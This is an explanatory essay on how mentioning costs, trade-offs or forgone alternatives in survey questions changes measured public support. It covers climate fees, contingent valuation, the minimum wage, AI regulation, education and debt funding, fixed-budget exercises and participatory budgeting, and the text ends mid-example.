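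Stokes and Warshaw concluded that a $10 rise would reduce support by more than any one of the benefits would increase it. But jobs and cleaner air together increased support by about as much as the $10 rise reduced it. If the effects add up, a bill with all three would be about as popular as a bill described without any of them. A survey that mentions only the cost will therefore underestimate support for a policy that also has those benefits.

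Stokes and Warshaw applied these effects to state-level estimates from a 2014 survey of more than 56,000 Americans, in which majorities in about 40 states supported a renewable energy requirement "even if electricity prices increase a little". If the $10 rise has the same effect everywhere, support would fall below half in 33 states. This is probably too pessimistic, because the 2014 question already mentioned a small price rise, so subtracting the full 13 points counts some of the cost twice. Stokes and Warshaw also thought a $10 rise very unlikely in the short term. The 2014 majorities show that a policy can keep majority support when the question mentions a vague cost such as "a little", which lets respondents imagine a rise they could accept.

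### One per cent of income

The same price in dollars is a heavier burden on poor people than on rich people, and it is hard to use in many countries at once. Surveys can instead ask people whether they would give a share of their income. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, of whom 69% said they would contribute 1% of their personal income to fight global warming and 89% wanted more political action.

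The first figure seems hard to reconcile with the American results. For someone earning $60,000 a year, 1% of income is $50 a month. In the AP-NORC survey of 2025, 24% supported a monthly fee of $40 and 18% supported one of $75. Part of the gap exists because Americans are a small part of the world's population. The questions also differ. A contribution sounds more voluntary than a fee imposed by Congress, and 1% sounds smaller than $50. AP-NORC's respondents could also choose "neither support nor oppose", and between 22% and 31% did so at each price. Interviewers asked the 1% question by telephone or face to face, and people can be embarrassed to tell a stranger that they would give nothing.

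According to Our World in Data, the same people guessed, on average, that 43% of their compatriots would contribute 1%. The site takes this as proof that people underestimate support for climate action. That is right if the 69% meant what they said, but respondents may instead have answered generously about themselves and more realistically about everyone else.

Like the climate fee question, the 1% question leaves out what the money would achieve. The responses are good evidence that most people accept some personal cost in principle, but much weaker evidence that they would vote for a tax of that size. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and 2018.

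### Contingent valuation

Economists have tried to fix these weaknesses with a more careful survey method, contingent valuation, which asks people to value a public good in money. It is called contingent because the answers depend on an imaginary market. The survey describes a specific change, such as protecting a named stretch of coast, how the government would bring it about, and how people would pay for it, often through a one-off tax. It then asks whether they would vote for the plan at a randomly assigned price.

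The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many were upset about the damage to it, and Alaska's government wanted to put a dollar value on that loss. The economist Richard Carson and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a plan to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years, given what it would cost them. The median household would pay about $31. Multiplying this by roughly 91 million households gave a total of $2.8 billion. Exxon, which stood to pay for the damage, funded research by economists who thought such numbers meaningless.

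The US government's ocean agency, NOAA, was writing rules for assessing oil spill damage and appointed a panel of experts to decide whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. The panel was led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates. In 1993 it concluded that the method could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court, provided that researchers followed strict guidelines. Among other things, interviewers should remind people that paying for the programme would leave them less to spend on other things, and that there are substitutes, such as other unspoiled coasts. People value a beach less when they remember that there are many others.

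This advice is a stronger version of the tax reminder because it also covers the rest of the household's budget and the alternatives to the good. It isn't clear that such reminders change answers much. In 1994 the economist John Loomis and colleagues tested them in a survey about protecting old-growth forests in Oregon from fire, and found no significant difference in what people said they would pay. Perhaps respondents had already thought about their budgets, or perhaps one more sentence in a long interview has little effect.

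The panel also wanted evidence that people would pay more for more protection. Critics had shown that people often would not. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to shopping malls in Atlanta what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so people valued saving 200,000 birds only about a tenth more than saving 2,000.

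Economists call this insensitivity to scope. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed to a worthy cause. If so, $80 measures how much people like to help birds, and dividing it by the number of birds is meaningless. A government could not use such answers to choose between two bird programmes.

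Defenders of contingent valuation had several replies. The bird survey also described 2,000 and 20,000 birds as less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so respondents may have thought that all three plans did little for the species. Participants filled in a questionnaire at a mall rather than taking part in the careful interviews that the NOAA panel wanted. Carson's 1997 review listed more than 30 experiments in which people did offer significantly more for a larger good. People can also rationally value the second thousand birds less than the first, just as they would a second umbrella.

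Each reply has some merit, but the last two resolve less than they seem to. A statistically significant increase can still be far too small. If people would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000, the survey passes Carson's test, but the result is odd unless people care almost entirely about the first few thousand birds. Opponents of the method, notably the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, therefore asked whether the increase was large enough to be plausible. That is hard to judge because nobody knows the true value of a bird. The safest reading is that a well-run survey can show that people value something, and sometimes that they value one thing more than another, but the dollar figure should not be taken at face value.

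### The environment or the economy

Many polls name a side effect instead of a price. Since 1984, Gallup has asked Americans whether to give priority to environmental protection, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", or to growth, even if the environment suffers to some extent. The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, offers a similar choice but names a more concrete side effect, slower growth "and some loss of jobs".

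Questions that ask people to choose between the environment and economic growth avoid the fault that Caplan found in the tax reminder, since both options have a drawback. Most people have often still chosen the environment, including 71% in Gallup's poll in 1990 and 65% in 2019. But in 2011, with unemployment around 9%, only 36% chose the environment and 54% chose growth. Which option gets a majority depends on how worried people are about the economy.

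Neither question states how much growth is at stake. An economy that grows by 1.9% a year instead of 2% will be about 2% smaller after 20 years than it would have been. If it grows by 1% a year, it will be about 18% smaller. Someone who would accept the first loss but refuse the second cannot answer either question accurately.

Some respondents don't believe they have to choose between the environment and economic growth. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans thought stricter environmental standards would help the economy than thought they would hurt it. In Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026), 55% of voters thought the country could fight climate change and lower energy costs together. In Napolitan's April poll, 41% thought it possible to fight climate change effectively without significant cuts to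 living standards, 27% thought it impossible and 32% weren't sure. When people like these choose the environment over growth, they may be rejecting the premise of the question, and are not necessarily agreeing to be poorer.

Environmental protection gets less support when the alternative is a household's energy supply. In April 2026, 59% of voters thought that cutting the cost and improving the reliability of electricity and gas was more important than reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and 29% thought the reverse, according to Napolitan News Service. Even Democrats leaned towards cost and reliability, with 50%. It also reported that in February, 72% of voters called the transition to solar power important, but 66% would pay no more than $50 a year to make solar a major source of energy. People are more willing to give up "growth" than to accept a higher electricity bill, although the comparison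 with Gallup's question isn't exact because greenhouse gases are a narrower subject than the environment.

A poll can also mention a side effect without asking respondents to weigh it. In September 2026, the Program for Public Consultation's *In Battleground States and Districts, People Agree on What To Do* reported that large majorities in both parties, in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts, wanted to cut emissions by 2% a year. Its press release acknowledged that the transition would eliminate jobs in coal, oil and gas, but the result it reported on this point was support for giving those workers money and training. People could support that aid whether or not they thought the emission cuts were worth the job losses.

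### A minimum wage that costs jobs

A minimum wage is a regulation whose cost falls on employers and does not appear in a government budget. Employers may respond by raising prices or hiring fewer people. In a March 2014 Bloomberg poll, 69% of Americans supported raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $10.10 an hour. The pollsters then told them that the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses legislation for Congress, estimated that the rise would increase the pay of 16.5 million workers and eliminate about 500,000 jobs. After hearing this, 57% called the trade-off unacceptable.

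This is one of the clearest cases in which a majority disappears, and the question was fairer than most because it included figures for both gains and losses. About 33 workers would get a raise for each job lost. Respondents may reasonably have thought that losing a job is far worse than missing a raise. They may also have imagined their own job among the 500,000 lost.

The poll does not show that people opposed the actual policy. The Budget Office's estimate was uncertain, ranging from almost no loss to a million jobs, and economists have disagreed for decades about whether moderate increases reduce employment at all. Someone can consistently support the rise, believe it will eliminate few jobs, and call a loss of 500,000 unacceptable. The same people also answered both questions, so some may have felt pressure to reconsider when the pollster mentioned job losses.

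### AI rules and slower development

The same issue arises in polls on artificial intelligence. *Views of AI and data centers*, a report for Navigator Research by Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), found strong support for more AI regulation in both parties in December 2025. But a cost-free question about AI regulation leaves out slower progress, which AI companies usually give as the main drawback of rules.

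Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, asked about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules, including large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 9% chose speed.

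The majority may have held up so well partly because many people don't regard slower AI development as a cost. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 44% expected AI to do more to hurt society over the next ten years, and 22% expected it to do more to help. For people who expect harm, slower development is another benefit of the rules, so the Gallup question doesn't ask them to accept a cost, as a question about a climate fee does.

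A harder test would ask people to give up something most of them want. In the same Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The majority for safety rules might well be smaller if respondents were told that the rules would let another country take the lead, or would delay a medical discovery by years. Respondents would need some idea of how likely such a loss was, and experts disagree about that too.

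Questions about data centres leave out the cost. In AP-NORC's July 2026 survey, 73% wanted to make data centres pay for upgrades to the electricity grid and 62% wanted to limit the number of new ones. Half thought data centres were at least somewhat beneficial for jobs and technological progress, but the survey did not ask how much of either they would give up for these measures.

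## Naming what would be cut instead

Stating a tax or a price shows people what a policy would cost but not what else the money could buy. If a town has $10 million and spends it on a clinic, it can't also build a $10 million school. The school is the forgone alternative, and its value is the clinic's opportunity cost. Survey questions rarely mention forgone alternatives, and experiments suggest that many people do not think of them unprompted.

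### Reminding shoppers

The best-known experiments are about shopping. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine that a film they had long wanted was on sale for $14.99. Half could buy it or "not buy" it, and 75% chose to buy. For the other half, the second option read "keep the $14.99 for other purchases", and 55% chose to buy. The new wording added no information, since anyone who doesn't buy the film still has the money.

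Similar reminders worked for other purchases. In the experiments below, people chose the cheaper option more often when prompted to think about other uses for the money.

| Cheaper course | Share taking it without a reminder | Share taking it with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Not buying the film | 25% | 45% |
| The cheaper of two iPods (among buyers) | 37% | 73% |
| The cheaper of two mugs, paid for with real money | 40% | 60% |
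| The cheaper of two stereos | 59% | 82% |
| The cheaper of two phones, after listing other things to buy for $20 | 30% | 47% |

The stereo experiment also tested whether people were only reacting to the price difference. One group read that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300, and 82% chose it. Another group read that the better stereo meant spending $300 more, and only 51% chose the cheaper one, about the same as with no reminder. Each group had fewer than 40 people, but the result suggests that people need to think of the money as something they could still spend.

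Thinking harder about the purchase did not have the same effect. In another experiment, some students had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing. Only 13% of them mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30% of those who had also read the reminder. Frederick and colleagues explain that people judge mostly by the information in front of them, and shoppers have to think of the alternatives themselves.

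Poor people might be expected to overlook opportunity costs less than others do, because a tight budget forces people to compare purchases. *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, by Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues, reports five large experiments that found no support for this idea.

The effect of a reminder depends on which alternative it mentions. The $300 left over from the stereo had much less influence when the suggested use was a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. Frederick and colleagues describe an anti-war website that expressed the cost of the Iraq war as nine Twinkies a day for every American for a year, which could make the war look cheap. President Eisenhower chose a better comparison in 1953, when he said that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in more than 30 cities. Pollsters can likewise raise support for a policy by naming a dull alternative,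 or lower it by naming an attractive one.

### Reminding people about public money

People might overlook alternatives even more when the money is not their own. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, tested this with 957 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants acted as policymakers and decided whether to invest in a public health programme. Those reminded that the money could go to other programmes were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to invest.

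Health may be a special case because people give it so much weight. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two treatments they had previously judged equally good overall, one with a lower health risk and the other with a lower cost. People who are indifferent should pick each about half the time, but the general public chose the safer treatment in 92% of cases and experts in 84%. They gave little weight to the savings, or to the care that the savings could have paid for. In *The psychology of opportunity costs*, Tinghög points to patient safety as an area where decision-makers rarely discuss other uses of the money openly.

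The reminder effect is real but smaller than the early experiments suggested. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments with about 12,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small. If 50% of people would choose an option without a reminder, about 40% would choose it with one. The experiments by Frederick and colleagues had much larger effects than the rest, probably because their samples were small. Without them, the average falls to 0.16, and about 43% would choose the option with a reminder.

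Maguire and colleagues found only three papers on public policy, with results ranging from no effect, in a study of health care rationing, to a large one, in a study that told people what prison sentences cost the state and each taxpayer. They had expected people to neglect alternatives more with public money than with their own, but the average effect was smaller for public money, a difference that could be due to chance. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a law article, argues that voters' neglect of what government programmes displace undermines democracy. The experiments support the weaker claim that a reminder of the alternatives changes the answers of perhaps 5 to 10 people in 100.

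These reminders did not specify which programme would lose money. Asking about cutting pensions to pay for schools does more than remind people of the cost, because it describes a different policy. Someone who always considers the alternatives could support more money for schools if it came from the defence budget and oppose it if it came from pensions. A large fall in support when a question names a cut therefore does not prove that people had neglected the cost.

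### Schools or pensions

The largest test of named cuts comes from the Investing in Education in Europe (INVEDUC) survey. In April and May 2014, interviewers spoke by phone with 8,905 randomly selected adults in Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About 27% of those approached took part.

One experiment varied how the government would pay for more education spending. According to *Education a top priority* (2017), a press release from the University of Konstanz, where the project's researchers worked, support was as follows:

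| How the government would pay | Support for more education spending |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 73% |
| Higher taxes | 54% |
| More public debt | 42% |
| Cuts in other parts of the welfare state, such as pensions | 27% |

A majority still expressed support when the question mentioned taxes, but naming pensions as a possible cut reduced support by 46 points. *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states*, the academic paper on these results, likewise reports that support fell most when the money came from cuts to social benefits.

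Another question in the same survey included a tax reminder that applied to both "more" and "much more" spending. Nearly 80% still wanted more spent on education. The two questions had different answer options, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the reminder clearly reduced support much less than the statement that taxes would rise. This fits the German Internet Panel experiment, in which a similar reminder barely affected support for pensions and health care.

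The survey also asked each person about four kinds of education: early childhood, general schooling, vocational training and higher education. *Investing in education in Europe* reports that, on average across the four, 57% wanted more spending and 48% would support a new tax to pay for it. The figures were 60% and 44% in Germany, and 64% and 39% in Italy. Sweden had the smallest gap, with 61% accepting a tax. The gap was smaller for general schooling, where 62% wanted more spending and 57% accepted a tax, than for higher education, where 53% wanted more spending and 38% accepted a tax.

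These gaps understate the effect of mentioning a tax, because the spending question already included the tax reminder. They are also less reliable than the experiment, because the same people answered both questions and may have tried to be consistent.

People who accepted a tax then said what share of their net income they would pay, from 0 to 10%. The average was about 3.3%, and only 6% would pay nothing, so most were willing to pay some of the tax themselves. The question came up separately for each kind of education, and 17% of respondents supported a new tax for all four. Someone who offered 3.3% each time would give up about 13% of their income, so the amounts are not believable as budgets. Italians were among the least willing to accept a tax, yet those who did offered more than 4% on average. This may be because people who accept a tax in a country where few do are unusually enthusiastic.

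Asking people to name a single priority is a milder test than asking them to name a cut. When respondents could choose only one area for extra spending, 29% chose education, 22% health care and 15% employment programmes. Education came first mainly because of Germany and Italy, which have large populations. Health care was the most popular choice in five of the eight countries. The answers show what people would add first, but not what they would give up for it.

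### Cutting government debt

So far, naming a cost has mostly reduced support for more spending or regulation. This doesn't necessarily mean that people want a smaller government once they know what it costs. Bremer and Bürgisser tested support for reducing government debt, a policy that usually appeals to people who want the government to spend less.

A 2018 survey covered 1,200 eligible voters in each of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, using an online panel matched to the population by age and gender. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with one of three randomly assigned statements that the government should reduce its debt. One statement included no cost, one added "even if that implies lower government spending" and one added "even if that implies higher taxes". With scores of 6 or more counted as support, 73% supported reducing debt when no cost was included,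 50% when it meant lower spending and 33% when it meant higher taxes.

Support fell by 40 points for taxes, about twice as much as for education in INVEDUC. Naming a cost therefore weakens support for saving money as well as for spending it, and lower support for a spending programme does not show that people secretly want a small state.

Using INVEDUC survey data, Bremer and Busemeyer (2022), in *Fiscal policy preferences, trade-offs, and support for social investment*, found that people who wanted a larger public sector were among those most opposed to paying for education by cutting other social programmes. People who were sceptical of the welfare state were more willing to accept such cuts. Many of those who rejected more education spending on those terms may have been defending pensions or unemployment benefits.

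When no cost was mentioned, Italians, whose government owed the most, were the keenest to reduce debt, and Germans, whose government owed the least, were the least keen. Most of the differences between countries disappeared once the statement mentioned higher taxes or lower spending.

Before rating the statement about debt, each respondent had completed an exercise in weighing taxes, spending and debt against each other. Yet 73% of those who saw the cost-free version supported reducing debt, which suggests that thinking about trade-offs in general doesn't lead people to consider a cost that a later question leaves out.

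### 141 balanced packages

That exercise was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package covered six items: pension spending, education spending, income tax for everyone, income tax on top earners, value-added tax (VAT) and government debt. Each item could rise, fall or stay the same, giving 3⁶ = 729 possible packages.

Most of these packages could not work as budgets. One might raise spending, cut taxes and reduce debt all at once. Bremer and Bürgisser kept only those in which every change that uses money (higher spending, lower taxes or paying off debt) was matched by one that provides it (lower spending, higher taxes or new borrowing).

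The remaining packages can be counted by how many changes they contain. One package changes nothing. With one use and one source of money, there are 6 choices for the use and 5 for the source, or 30 packages. With two of each, there are 15 ways to pick the uses and 6 ways to pick the sources from the remaining items, or 90 packages. With three of each, there are 20. The total is 1 + 30 + 90 + 20 = 141.

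Each respondent made five choices, each between two packages. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people chose a package, compared with leaving that item unchanged.

| Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| **Provides money** | |
| Higher income tax on top earners | +11.3 points |
| More government debt | −1.7 points |
| Higher VAT | −6.4 points |
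| Higher income tax for everyone | −6.8 points |
| **Uses money** | |
| More for pensions | +3.1 points |
| More for education | +2.1 points |
| Less government debt | no effect |
| Lower VAT or income tax for everyone | no effect |
| Lower income tax on top earners | −11.1 points |

Cuts to pensions and education also made packages less popular, though by less than higher VAT or a higher income tax for everyone.

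Debt reduction, which 73% had supported when no cost was named, added nothing to a package's appeal. Bremer and Bürgisser conclude that people have a position on debt but do not prioritize it. That is a fair reading, but the table shows that cutting the taxes everyone pays was no more attractive. Apart from tax cuts for top earners, the uses of the money differed in appeal by only about 3 points, while the sources differed by 18, so people cared more about who would pay than about how the money would be used. Even right-leaning and high-income respondents favoured higher taxes on top earners, which agrees with Zacher's American results on bundles of benefits and taxes.

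The method has two limitations. The packages balanced in the number of changes but not in euros, since no item had an amount attached. A rise in the top rate of income tax might pay for only a small part of a rise in pensions, and respondents could imagine whatever sums they liked. Balanced packages also make it impossible to change one item while holding the others fixed, so the effects can't be fully separated. Bremer and Bürgisser handled this with ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero. Comparisons between two sources of money, or between two uses of it, depend much less on that technique than the size of any single effect does.

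### Taxes or cuts

The education and debt experiments seem to contradict each other. When the goal was more education spending, 54% accepted higher taxes and 27% accepted cuts elsewhere. When the goal was less debt, 33% accepted higher taxes and 50% accepted lower spending. Differences between countries can't be the main reason, because INVEDUC also covered all four countries in the debt study.

A likely explanation is that the education question named pensions as a possible cut, while the debt question mentioned only "lower government spending". If a question doesn't name the cut, each respondent can imagine cutting a programme they dislike. One may think of defence and another of farm subsidies, and both will accept "cuts" even if most people oppose cutting either one.

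In INVEDUC, respondents who wanted more spending on social benefits and services were asked how the government should pay for it. Bremer and Busemeyer report that 33% of the whole sample wanted more social spending paid for by cutting "other areas", while 13% wanted it paid for with higher taxes or debt. People therefore preferred unnamed cuts to taxes, although elsewhere in the survey they preferred taxes to cuts in programmes "such as pensions".

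The researchers also asked randomly chosen groups about specific cuts. Only 21% agreed with a 10% rise in education spending paid for by cutting unemployment benefits, and 8.5% agreed when the cut was to old-age pensions instead. For a similar increase in support for families with young children, the figures were 18% and 9.6%. By comparison, a third of the sample liked the general idea of paying for social programmes with cuts.

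The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about social spending in general, so "other areas" probably meant things like defence, on which only 20% of respondents wanted to spend more. Unemployment benefits and pensions are social programmes, so someone could consistently choose cuts in answer to the first question and reject cuts to either programme. Answers depend on which programme a question names, as well as on whether it names one.

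A later survey shows that naming the programme to be cut doesn't always eliminate majority support. For *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity* (2022), Bremer and Bürgisser asked 1,200 people in each of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom about education spending in 2018. Support was 88% when no trade-off was mentioned, 61% if it meant less spending on training for the unemployed, 55% if it meant less on pensions and 44% if it meant less on childcare.

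Part of the large gap between 55% and 8.5% for much the same exchange comes from the wording and the answer scale. INVEDUC described a definite government plan to cut pensions, and counted "neither agree nor disagree" as a lack of support. The later survey said that more education spending would imply lower pension spending, and people answered on a scale from 0 to 10. It also found more support than INVEDUC when no cost was named, so its format or its online sample probably made agreement easier. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many people would vote for the exchange.

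In the balanced packages, people minded named cuts to pensions and education less than higher VAT or a higher income tax for everyone, so naming a cut is not enough to make people prefer taxes. But the taxes in these packages were specific too, whereas "higher taxes" in the INVEDUC experiment could have meant taxes on the rich, which were the most popular source of money in the packages.

| Comparison | Description of the cut | Description of the tax | What people preferred |
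|---|---|---|---|
| More education spending (INVEDUC) | Specific | Vague | Taxes |
| More social spending (INVEDUC) | Vague | Vague | Cuts |
| Less government debt | Vague | Vague | Cuts |
| Balanced packages | Specific | Specific, on everyone | Cuts |
| Balanced packages | Specific | Specific, on top earners | Taxes |

People preferred spending cuts over taxes unless the tax fell on top earners, or the question named a programme to cut but did not say who would pay the tax. The apparent contradiction therefore probably comes largely from how precisely each question described the costs.

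The goal may matter too. Paying for schools by cutting pensions takes from one service to give to another, while a tax brings in new money. Paying off debt with a tax gives taxpayers no new service, which may be why that version was so unpopular. None of these studies varied the goal and the description of the cost separately. An experiment could do so by asking some people about more education spending and others about less debt, with each paid for by either unnamed cuts or cuts to pensions. If naming the cut is what lowers support, support should fall by a similar amount for both goals when the question mentions pensions.

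## Dividing a fixed budget

Most of the experiments so far set one policy against one cost that the researchers chose. A fixed-budget question instead asks people to divide a limited total among several uses, so they decide where the money should come from.

### Every possible swap

A short survey can cover a whole budget if it asks about one swap at a time. Hansen (1998), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance*, analysed questions of this kind about four quantities in the US federal budget: domestic spending, defence spending, taxes and the deficit. Spending has to equal taxes plus the deficit, so changing one of the four means changing at least one other. The four quantities form six pairs, and each pair can move in two directions, which makes 12 possible swaps. For example, people could pay higher taxes for more domestic spending, or accept less domestic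 spending for lower taxes.

The questions came from the 1995 pilot for the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Of the 704 people selected, 486 gave an interview that August or September and were asked 12 questions about trade-offs between programmes, taxes and the deficit (Rosenstone, Miller and Kinder 1999, *American National Election Study*).

Asking about every swap lets researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose someone favours higher taxes to pay for domestic programmes, and also favours a larger deficit to pay for lower taxes. The two tax changes cancel out, so this person has in effect agreed to borrow more for domestic programmes. Rejecting that swap would be inconsistent.

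Hansen found that opinion was remarkably well structured and that people overwhelmingly preferred the existing budget. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, cite this as evidence that surveys, rather than respondents, are to blame when people ask for impossible budgets. People can give consistent answers when the questions include the budget constraint.

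But Hansen's two findings are connected, because someone who says no to all 12 swaps is perfectly consistent, whether they weighed each one carefully or distrust change. High consistency is therefore less impressive in a public that mostly says no. In the older polls that Brubaker reprints, by contrast, majorities were willing to move the education budget both up and down. Those polls asked what people would accept, which is a weaker test than asking what they support.

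Yeh (1998), in *How People Evaluate Budget Priorities*, found a similar attachment to the existing budget in Michigan. A random sample of 128 voters in one township answered ordinary spending questions and also judged whole packages of state spending on education, health and welfare, public safety and the environment, with taxes held constant. In the ordinary questions, the most popular option was to reduce overall spending. When voters judged packages and could see which services would shrink, keeping spending as it was came virtually first.

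### Filling in the whole budget

Swaps between four broad quantities don't show whether people would rather take money from farm subsidies or from highways. In 2015 the political scientist Adam Bonica tried a more detailed method, an interactive computer questionnaire that started with the actual federal budget and let people move money between spending areas while taxes and the deficit stayed the same. But his respondents were a convenience sample of American undergraduates, and Barnes and colleagues point out that this is little evidence that the general public could manage the task.

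Voice of the People's *The Federal Budget* describes a later American survey, from June 2025, that did not fix the total, so respondents could increase spending on one item without cutting another. They saw 32 lines of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, with a short description and the authorised amount for each, and could raise or lower any line. The deficit, which began at $1.9 trillion, stayed on screen and changed with every decision.

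Respondents used this freedom to borrow less. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different*, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats agreed on changes that would reduce the deficit by $463 billion, with more than 90% of the reduction coming from higher taxes. This seems to conflict with the study by Bremer and Bürgisser, in which lower debt did not make a package more appealing. The survey had a bubble that kept the deficit in view and gave respondents arguments for and against reducing it. Both probably made the deficit seem more important than it would have in an ordinary interview.

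People's answers to these exercises are also unstable. Groot and Pommer (1989) had people repeat a budget game within a month, and the two sets of answers typically correlated at around 0.3, so a person's first answer accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the second. Neither the respondents' social and political characteristics nor the information they received explained the differences. Random variation largely cancels out in an average over a thousand people, so the game can still describe a population, but it is a poor guide to what any one person wants.

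### Two budgets on a tax statement

Barnes and colleagues looked for a task that was easier than writing a budget but in which the amounts still added up exactly. British taxpayers receive an annual summary of how the government divided their taxes among areas such as health, pensions and defence. In 2018 the researchers showed people a simplified version of this summary beside an alternative and asked which they preferred.

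A computer built each alternative in three steps:

1. It decided at random whether total tax would rise, fall or stay the same, with a one in three chance of each, and picked the size of any change at random.
2. It picked three spending areas at random. It never picked debt interest or government administration, because governments have little choice about what they spend on these.
3. It drew new amounts for the three areas at random, keeping them in the region of current spending, so that total spending changed by exactly as much as total tax.

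In an invented example, someone who pays £5,000 might see an alternative with a £5,100 bill, £150 more for health, £50 more for schools and £100 less for defence. These changes balance in pounds, whereas the balanced packages in the debt study matched only the number of changes.

No respondent made enough choices to reveal their own ideal budget, so Barnes and colleagues estimated preferences for the population as a whole. Their statistical model estimates the spread of ideal budgets that best explains everyone's choices, and how the average differs by age, party and other characteristics.

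Barnes and colleagues estimated that the British would accept a 7% rise in tax to pay for more spending in many areas, including some of the most expensive, such as pensions, education and health. People favoured cuts in only a few small areas, such as overseas aid and contributions to the European Union's budget. Younger people wanted less spending than older people did on everything except culture, overseas aid and the EU, although they had voted heavily for Labour, the main party of the left.

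Barnes and colleagues tested the model by asking a new sample to choose between the current budget and the average ideal budget the model had produced. The model predicted that 73% would choose the new budget, but only 58% did. They called this a moderate success by the standard they had set in advance. The model also correctly predicted which kinds of people would be more supportive.

The 58% figure is more reliable than the model's estimate because it comes from a direct choice and does not depend on the model's assumptions. In the main experiment each person judged changes to three areas, while the average ideal budget changed many areas at once, so the model's estimate was for a kind of proposal that respondents had never seen. Even so, 58% support for a budget with higher taxes is far from the attachment to existing policy that Hansen found. The settings may explain part of the difference,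 since the studies took place in different countries 23 years apart, and by 2018 Britain had had several years of tight limits on public spending. The method may also have contributed, since the final proposal combined the most popular changes, whereas Hansen's respondents judged one swap at a time. Respondents did not have to pay the tax in either study.

### Splitting a city's money

The simplest fixed-budget question offers only two uses for the money. Pacific Standard's *We All Want More of Everything—Except Taxes* describes an experiment in which a city had a set sum to divide between job training and hiring more police to identify and deport undocumented immigrants. The researchers report that 52% gave "the lion's share" to job training, 4% gave it to immigration enforcement, and about a quarter split the money equally. Some respondents first read hypothetical economic forecasts, but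 these did not change their preferences.

These figures make opinion look more lopsided than it was. Republicans were almost evenly divided. Among them, 40% gave most of the money to job training and 25% split it equally, which leaves about 35% who gave most of it to enforcement. Among Democrats, 13% gave most of it to enforcement. The overall share who did so must therefore have been well above 4%, so "the lion's share" has to mean much more than half.

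The answers still differ sharply from those to cost-free questions. The same article cites Gallup polls in which 68% wanted the government to spend more on border enforcement. People can want that and still think a city has better uses for its money than deportations.

In 2020, the city of Austin, Texas, asked residents to adjust its budget on a website that Gelauff and Goel's team designed. According to their paper *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2024), residents saw how the city divided its general fund among 11 services, including the police, and could move money between services in steps of $250,000. They could not cut any service by more than 5%, and their budget had to match the original total before they could submit it.

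The exercise opened on 1 May. On 25 May police officers in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and responses rose from fewer than 100 a day to more than 1,000, most of them favouring cuts to police funding. The combined budget the team reported to the city cut police funding by 3%.

That 3% is hard to interpret because of the 5% limit. The city announced a cut of $11 million, or 2.5%, which implies a police budget of about $440 million, so residents could cut at most about $22 million. A resident who wanted to halve the police budget therefore gave the same answer as one who wanted to cut it by 5%. The limit kept the answers realistic but hid how much residents disagreed.

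Participants also chose themselves, since anyone who declared that they lived in Austin could take part. Gelauff and Goel checked whether the shift after the killing came from different people taking part. Changes in demographics could not explain it, and support for further cuts persisted among the 1,237 people who took part in a similar exercise in 2021. They conclude that opinion did change, so the priorities people set under a fixed total can shift within a week.

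### Voting on projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a real public budget. It began in Brazil in 1989, and more than 7,000 cities have used some version of it. Kale, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Can Interactive Visualization do for Participatory Budgeting in Chicago?*, describe how it works in some of Chicago's 50 wards, which use it to distribute up to $1.5 million a year. Residents propose projects such as road repairs or playgrounds, committees check that they are legal and feasible and estimate their cost, and a handful go on a ballot. The ward's elected representative considers the votes but makes the final decision.

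The usual ballot gives voters little reason to think about cost. On an example ballot that Kale and colleagues adapted from a real Chicago one, residents were to select three items from a list that ranged from picnic tables at $36,000 to street resurfacing at $475,000. Each item counted as one choice, whatever its price.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of 100, and each voter may approve as many projects as they like. A swimming pool costs 90 and gets 60 approvals. Four playgrounds cost 25 each and get 50 approvals each. If the town funds the project with the most approvals first, it builds the pool and has 10 left, which isn't enough for a playground.

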